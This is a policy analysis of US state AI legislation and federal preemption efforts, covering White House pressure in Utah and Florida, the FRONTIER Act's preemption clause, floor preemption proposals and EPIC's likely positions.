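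Fiefia had a second AI bill that session, and there is no sign that the White House opposed it. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that a companion chatbot isn't human, and barred the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Schultz promised to move it forward, and the House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20. Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader to whom the White House had addressed its objection to H.B. 286. The Senate still voted it down on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute.

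Utah's senators were willing to reject an AI bill that had drawn no known federal objection, so H.B. 286 might have failed in the Senate too. But House leaders clearly weren't against AI rules in general, and the bill they stopped was the one the White House was calling about. Federal pressure is the most likely reason H.B. 286 never got a House vote.

The episode also casts doubt on the administration's stated worry about a patchwork of state laws. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a critical commentary, notes that H.B. 286 largely copied California's S.B. 53 and could defer to federal rules on reporting incidents. Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's law closer to California's, but when Utah tried to do the same, the White House called the bill unfixable. The simplest explanation is that the administration doesn't want states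 to regulate frontier developers at all, even with identical laws, which would fit its March framework.

### Florida waits for Washington

In Florida, a leading Republican cited Trump's order as his reason for refusing a bill. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over children's use of chatbots and require companies to disclose when people are talking to one. DeSantis agrees with EPIC on little else, but he took almost the same position on preemption. In December 2025, days after the order, he said "an executive order can't block the states" and that only Congress could preempt them (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*).

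The state Senate passed the bill, but the House didn't take it up. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had contacted the House speaker, Daniel Perez, and his staff about opposing it. DeSantis put the bill on the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate passed it again, 37 to 1. Perez again refused to take it up. He told reporters that Trump had issued an order stating that "the federal government should handle the AI policies of this country", according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026).

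The order didn't require Perez to wait, least of all on child safety. He used it as a statement of what his party's president wanted, and it didn't need legal force for that.

He had other reasons, though. ClickOrlando's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights frozen in Florida House* (2026) quotes him saying in February that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". That view would have led him to block the AI bill even without Trump. He was also feuding with DeSantis. On the same day, he blocked the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions, a subject unrelated to Trump's order. Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* treats both refusals as part of that feud.

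### Republicans against the White House

Other Republicans complained openly about the pressure. In a joint letter, a group of Republican state lawmakers said they were "deeply concerned by the work of officials seeking to pressure lawmakers" in Utah and elsewhere, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Fiefia suffered no obvious political harm from his bill or the White House memo against it. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, though voters had many things to weigh besides AI.

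Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said a week after the memo that "regulation should be left to the states". He meant mostly the regulation of products, and he distinguished selling "sexualized chatbots" to children in Utah from developing a model to compete with China. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that by September Cox was asking Congress for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, which are two of the main parts of H.B. 286. Cox disagrees with Trump about whether AI companies need such rules, but he seems content for Congress to write them.

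### Asking is not ordering

None of this contradicts EPIC's legal claim. The White House asked Utah legislators not to pass a bill, so there was no law to void. Federal officials are free to make that request, but they could not have ordered the legislators to comply. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that even Congress may not forbid a state legislature from passing a law, although Congress can preempt the law afterward by regulating companies directly.

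But the law gives a state much less help against a request than against an order. In court, the Justice Department has to give a judge a legal reason to strike down a state law, but neither a House speaker who leaves a bill off the calendar nor the official who phoned him has to give one. In Utah, the administration never had to produce a legal theory. Butler's point that the order can accomplish "not many" things fairly describes its legal effects, but it leaves out how useful the order can be to a legislator looking for a reason to wait.

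This kind of pressure also has limits that preemption doesn't. It works on one legislature at a time, mostly on politicians who care what Trump thinks, and it ends when they change their minds. Sam Garrison, who agreed with Perez in April, took over as Florida's speaker in November. He urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency, after two years of deferring to Washington, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026).

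### Taking companies to court

State attorneys general can act without a new bill. In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

That summary doesn't name a statute, and the accusation could fall under more than one. California's general consumer law, which applied to businesses long before AI, covers misleading the public. S.B. 53 also penalizes certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If Congress enacted the White House's framework, a claim under general consumer law would be more likely to survive preemption than one under S.B. 53. Even the general claim might be preempted, because a suit over how OpenAI tests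 its models looks much like regulating AI development.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring over its chatbot's possible contact with the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University. He did so without the AI law Governor DeSantis wanted, which the state House was refusing to pass. At least two large states, one Republican-led and one Democratic-led, have now taken action against OpenAI. The clearest case of a state holding back is Colorado, which agreed not to enforce its AI law while xAI's suit is pending.

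### What would show an effect

It is hard to tell how much federal pressure has held states back, because other pressures also discourage them from passing AI laws. Technology companies lobby against many of the bills the White House opposes. Legislators worry about costs and about driving companies away, and some, like Perez, are involved in political disputes in their own states. The public evidence is also incomplete. Reporters learned about the calls to Fiefia because someone told them, and a count of bills would not include a draft that a legislator quietly dropped after a similar call.

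A better test would compare bills instead of state totals, roughly like this:

1. Sort the bills of 2025 and 2026 into subjects the administration attacked, such as discrimination and duties on frontier developers, and subjects it promised to spare, such as child safety.
2. For each state, work out how much leftover BEAD money it was waiting for as a share of its budget.
3. See how the share of bills that passed changed from one year to the next, leaving out the states with no regular session in 2026.

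If the risk of losing broadband money held states back, bills on the attacked subjects should have done worst in the states with the most to lose, while bills on the spared subjects held up there. Industry lobbying wouldn't easily produce that pattern, since companies have no particular reason to lobby harder where a state is owed more for broadband. Babwah Brennen's comparison can't show the pattern because he groups all AI laws together and uses each state's whole BEAD allocation. Comparing attacked and spared subjects might still be inconclusive, because there are only a handful of frontier bills to count. It would also miss pressure unrelated to money, which seems to be the kind the White House used in Utah.

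Comparing Utah with Illinois doesn't show whether White House pressure made a difference either. Both states considered transparency bills for frontier developers in the same year, and only the Illinois bill passed, but Democrats run Illinois and had little reason to do what Trump wanted. A better comparison would be between two Republican states with similar bills, where the White House contacted only one of the states.

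Florida may provide a rough test of the order's effect in 2027. DeSantis leaves office that January and Perez will no longer be speaker, so their feud will be over, but Trump's order will still be in force. If the House passes a chatbot bill then, the feud and Perez's own doubts probably did more than the order to stop the last one.

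## What Congress could do, and what EPIC would accept

Phone calls and threats to a state's grants can stop an AI law only if the state's politicians give in. EPIC and the White House agree that Congress could pass an act overriding a law the state wants to keep. They disagree about what the act should contain, and much of its effect would depend on a few words in its preemption clause.

### Why "relates to" is so broad

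Butler warned in December 2025 about the House versions of the Kids Online Safety Act and the COPPA update, because both would bar any state law that "relates to the provisions" of the bill. A clause that barred only conflicting laws would block far fewer state laws.

Suppose federal law requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects a child's data, and a state bans the sale of children's location data. A company can obey both, so the state ban would survive a clause that preempts only conflicting state laws. But both rules concern children's data, so the ban "relates to" the federal rule, and a judge could strike it down under a "relates to" clause even though it doesn't obstruct the federal rule.

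COPPA currently overrides only state rules that are "inconsistent" with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this wording lets families sue under state law over conduct that COPPA also forbids. Those claims would probably fail if the wording were "relates to" instead.

The Supreme Court has interpreted similar words before. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" fares, routes or services, and in 1992 the Court held that states couldn't use their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. Three years later, in a case about employee benefits, the Court warned that "relate to" has no natural stopping point if taken literally, and told judges to look at what Congress was trying to achieve. So Butler was describing the worst case. But looking at Congress's aim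 helps the states only if that aim was modest, and the sponsors of these bills wanted one federal rulebook.

### The June draft

The Great American AI Act was an unlikely deal between Obernolte, who had supported the failed moratorium, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI. On May 21, 2026, two weeks before any text was published, Tech Oversight Project (2026) and other advocacy groups sent Trahan a letter reminding her that she had been on their side and urging her to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws.

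The draft appeared on June 4. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

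Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into three groups:

- Laws the draft would "federalize": California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, all on frontier safety.
- Laws it would preempt: California's A.B. 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of S.B. 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.
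- Laws it would preserve: rules on how people deploy and use AI, general laws on matters such as civil rights and consumer privacy, and product liability claims.

To "federalize" a state law is to preempt it and put a federal law in its place. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing and preempting. Once Congress has copied and displaced a state's law, the state can no longer tighten it. However, the draft's bar on state laws had a three-year limit. If Congress did nothing, the bar would expire and the federal duties would remain, leaving something close to a floor that states could build on.

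Few people outside the sponsoring group seemed satisfied. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. A group of 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they objected that the draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers" while the technology was changing quickly. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that had already bought advertisements against the plan in Trahan's home state.

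Many critics did not object to the federal duties. Signers of the letter organized by Demand Progress conceded that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" and argued that Congress could pass them without taking any power from the states. In a letter quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a coalition asked for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. LawAI offered the most useful criticism. In its commentary, it opposed the draft as written but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

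### What the FRONTIER Act would stop

The sponsors' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, came close to that description. They introduced it on July 23. According to Lori Trahan's office, they had rewritten the preemption language after criticism from Public Knowledge, which then backed the bill.

Section 9(b) of the text, listed by LegiScan as H.R. 9925, would stop states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

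- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and other independent checks on that work;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

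Under four savings clauses, states may still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors from AI systems, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases and use of AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors present the bill as one national standard for a few very large companies. The case for one rule is strongest here because the bill deals with how companies develop models.

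The bill is much narrower than the June draft in subject, but it has no expiration date. The three-year pause became a permanent ceiling.

It also doesn't define "new", which could decide the fate of S.B. 53. If "new" means "enacted after this act", California keeps S.B. 53, which was already in force. If it means "beyond what federal law requires", California could enforce only the parts that match federal law. The sponsors seem to have intended something harsher than either. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is "aimed at" statutes like S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315. A judge who cares about Congress's purpose would give that weight, but one who sticks to the text might ask what "new" adds under that reading.

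Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, but nothing in Section 9 delays the preemption. If the clause does cover S.B. 53, California's plans could stop being mandatory a year before the federal ones are due.

Some companies might not be required to have a plan at all. California's S.B. 53 requires one from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires one only from those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer that has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI in that time must have a plan under California law today. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require one, and Section 9(b) would probably stop California from doing so. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, which would widen this gap, but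 not lower them.

The sponsors did let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue over violations. But if the U.S. attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause until the federal one is over, and a weak federal settlement might end the state's case permanently. States have reason to worry, since the Justice Department has twice supported xAI against them.

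ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The whistleblower criticism is mostly fair. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, but that isn't the same as reporting that a company has ignored its own safety plan.

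### Two kinds of state law under each wording

Two examples show the practical differences. The first is S.B. 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The second is a chatbot law with the terms of Fiefia's second Utah bill, which would have required hourly reminders to minors and banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm. That bill failed, but other states have passed similar laws.

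The table shows what would happen to them under the original 2025 House moratorium, the two Obernolte and Trahan texts, and the kind of floor Trahan now wants. It includes A.B. 2013 because the June and July texts treat that law differently.

| State rule | Ten-year moratorium | June draft | Section 9(b) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53's plans and incident reports | Fall | Fall for three years, with federal duties in their place | Probably fall, depending on "new" | Stricter parts survive |
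| S.B. 53's whistleblower protection | Probably falls | Gives way to a federal version | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbot safeguards for minors | Fall | Survive as rules on use | Survive | Survive |
| A.B. 2013's training data summaries | Fall | Fall for three years | Probably survive | Survive |

The moratorium column is the simplest because the moratorium would have stopped enforcement of nearly any law aimed at AI and put nothing in those laws' place. A general ban on fraud or discrimination would have survived, but S.B. 53 and the chatbot law both target AI specifically.

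A.B. 2013 shows how much the sponsors gave up between June and July. It requires summaries of training data, which have little to do with weapons or runaway models, so Section 9(b) shouldn't cover it, and xAI would have to keep fighting the law in court.

The chatbot law looks safe under Section 9(b) because reminders and a ban on encouraging self-harm don't fall into any of the three areas, and a savings clause preserves protections for minors anyway. If the state also made companies report every conversation in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, that rule could fall into the incident-reporting area, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to catastrophes. The savings clause would still preserve the rule for minors, but for adults the state would have to argue that it was regulating the use of AI. A court could rule either way on that argument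 in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI both builds its models and runs the chatbot, and the bill's definition of a developer leaves out only companies that are "solely" deployers.

Savings clauses also don't always protect the laws they list. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal plan to phase airbags in gradually, although the federal car safety law had a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits. The savings clauses in the FRONTIER Act limit only "this section", so a company could still argue that a state law obstructs another part of the act. California's consumer law would be an obvious target for that argument if the state used it to challenge how a company tests its models, since the act sets up its own system for checking that.

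### Who decides what is "more protective"?

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that calls for floor preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would leave more protective state laws in place and override weaker ones. The federal rules would also apply where a state had none. Trahan had proposed a broad ceiling that would expire in June, then a narrow one that would not expire in July, and the November outline has no ceiling. Criticism explains the first change. The second came after Democrats had won the House, which suggests that Trahan no longer needed to concede as much to Obernolte, though the coalition had already demanded a floor five months earlier.

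A floor is easy to apply to the minimum wage because anyone can see that $15 is more than $7.25. AI safety duties are harder to compare. S.B. 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the FRONTIER Act gives it 72 hours, so the federal rule is stricter on deadlines. But the state rule is stricter on safety plans, because S.B. 53 requires them from some companies that the federal bill leaves out. If a judge compares the laws as wholes, California might keep all of S.B. 53 or lose all of it. Comparing them duty by duty seems closer to the purpose of a floor, and would let the state keep its wider coverage but not its slower deadline.

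Even then, some comparisons have no clear answer. The FRONTIER Act lets developers black out parts of a published report to protect security. A state law that allowed fewer redactions would give the public more to check, but it might also help attackers. A broader floor that covered children's chatbots would raise a similar difficulty. Strict age checks may protect minors, but they can require everyone to hand over identification, which a privacy group might not consider protective.

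Congress has assigned this kind of decision in at least three ways:

- To the courts, with help from a definition. Federal medical privacy rules let "more stringent" state laws survive and spell out what that means, and judges apply the test when somebody sues.
- To a federal agency. Under the 1999 law on financial privacy, a state may give consumers greater protection, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether the protection is greater.
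- To the state, subject to review. California can set its own car emissions standards if it determines that they are, taken together, at least as protective as federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds a specific fault, such as an arbitrary determination.

For AI, who decides which rules are more protective matters more than the word "floor". The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, the natural official to compare state and federal rules. But the December 2025 order told the same department to draw up the list of "onerous" state laws. If Congress let Commerce decide, it would give the executive branch the power that EPIC says it lacks, and EPIC could no longer object that no statute authorized it.

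Letting courts decide would be safer for the states but slower, and companies would face years of uncertainty while judges reviewed the laws one by one. Congress could avoid much of the problem by dropping the comparison and letting a state add any requirement that a company can meet while obeying the federal act. A 15-day deadline would then do no harm, because a company that reports within 72 hours has met it.

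### What EPIC would accept

EPIC doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the June draft, the FRONTIER Act or Trahan's November outline. Its view of them has to be inferred from what it has said about other bills, and most of that is about privacy.

A federal floor would give EPIC what Fitzgerald has asked for. Her main argument for a floor is that Congress is too slow to keep up. That argument is a little weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against most bills, because Commerce would have to review its rules for safety plans at least once a year and could strengthen them without a new vote in Congress. But Commerce could also choose not to strengthen them, and under the July text the states couldn't make up for it.

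It is harder to tell whether EPIC would accept that text. Section 9 is roughly the kind of narrow ceiling that Butler seemed willing to tolerate in a privacy law, and it is narrower than the "relates to" bills that alarmed him. It lets states keep regulating nearly everything EPIC works on, including privacy, hiring software and tenant scores. Public Knowledge, which often takes EPIC's side, found it narrow enough to support. But Fitzgerald objects to ceilings in general, and EPIC has praised states for acting on new risks that Congress hasn't addressed.

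EPIC has been much clearer about what it wants in a privacy law. After Fitzgerald testified against the SECURE Data Act, EPIC called for strict limits on data collection by companies, extra protection for sensitive data, limits on using data to discriminate, and strong enforcement. It also offered to work with any member of Congress who wanted such a law. The FRONTIER Act contains almost none of this because it deals with catastrophes. EPIC would have little to gain from the bill and, as long as the savings clauses hold, not much to lose, which could explain its silence.

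The greater danger for EPIC may be a later amendment. Once a bill with a narrow preemption clause starts advancing through Congress, legislators can add the House's privacy bill or change "new substantive obligations" to "relates to". Such a change would also give the Justice Department a federal statute that conflicts with state AI laws, which it has had trouble finding.

### Rival bills

Senator Blackburn led the vote to remove the moratorium in 2025, but she supports preemption when federal rules come with it. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) describes her proposal as an attempt to write the December 2025 order into law alongside a broad set of federal rules. The draft text from her office includes rules on children's online safety and a ban on minors using AI companions, which would make a state's hourly reminders to minors largely unnecessary. Jung describes the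 bill as preempting state laws that conflict with it. Conflicting laws would give way under the Supremacy Clause anyway, but a bill with many federal duties creates many chances for conflict.

A lower-profile bill from Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would make a Commerce Department center responsible for helping agencies develop voluntary AI standards. Jung thinks agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems legally unlikely to me, because courts infer field preemption from thorough federal regulation, and voluntary standards don't bind anyone.

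A more serious Senate effort had no public text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would also override state AI laws, but it is unclear how many without the text.

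Jung quotes Anthropic's argument that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". If Congress wrote that rule into the FRONTIER Act, a judge who was unsure what "new" meant would have to side with California. The rule would help the states less against the phrase "relates to", which is very broad but not especially ambiguous.

Some Democrats would rather not bargain over preemption. In March, Don Beyer of Virginia and four House colleagues introduced a bill to prohibit federal preemption of state AI laws, with a companion from Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). The bill could stop agencies from trying to override the states, but a later Congress could repeal it or pass a conflicting law.

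### A Democratic House

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Every bill that Congress hasn't passed by then expires, including H.R. 9925, which Trahan and Obernolte would have to introduce again. The bill had only been referred to two House committees when LegiScan recorded its status in September.

The new majority will be able to block a vote on a broad ceiling, which removes the easiest route for the White House's March framework and for the "relates to" clauses. But House Democrats don't agree on what to pass instead. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, joined Trahan in sponsoring the July bill. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the Democrats' AI commission, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Axios expected in June that a Democratic majority would start from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's bipartisan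 deal. That may be another reason she moved to a floor.

Passing a floor is much harder than blocking a ceiling. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and neither party can supply them alone. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers must override his veto. The White House had been "skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and a floor would add federal requirements while leaving stricter state ones in place. Trump would have to give up the single rule he has asked for since 2025. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously, but many of those senators would not vote for new federal duties.

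A bill that could pass would probably look more like the July text than the November outline, with strict federal duties for a few companies and preemption limited to those duties. Republicans could call it a national standard while Democrats pointed to what the states had kept. Lawmakers would fight over what the July bill left vague, especially the meaning of "new" and what happens to state laws in the first year.

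House Democrats could also act against the December 2025 order without settling any of this, by attaching a provision to a spending bill that bars Commerce or the Justice Department from using federal money to carry out the order. Republicans tried the same tactic for the opposite purpose with the 2025 defense bill. The provision would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature, but a president is more reluctant to veto a bill that keeps the government open.

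If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their laws and their power to write more. EPIC would prefer that to a weak federal law that bars states from passing stronger ones, a position Fitzgerald took before Congress on the SECURE Data Act. Inaction would most hurt people in states with few AI laws, because they would gain the most from a federal minimum.
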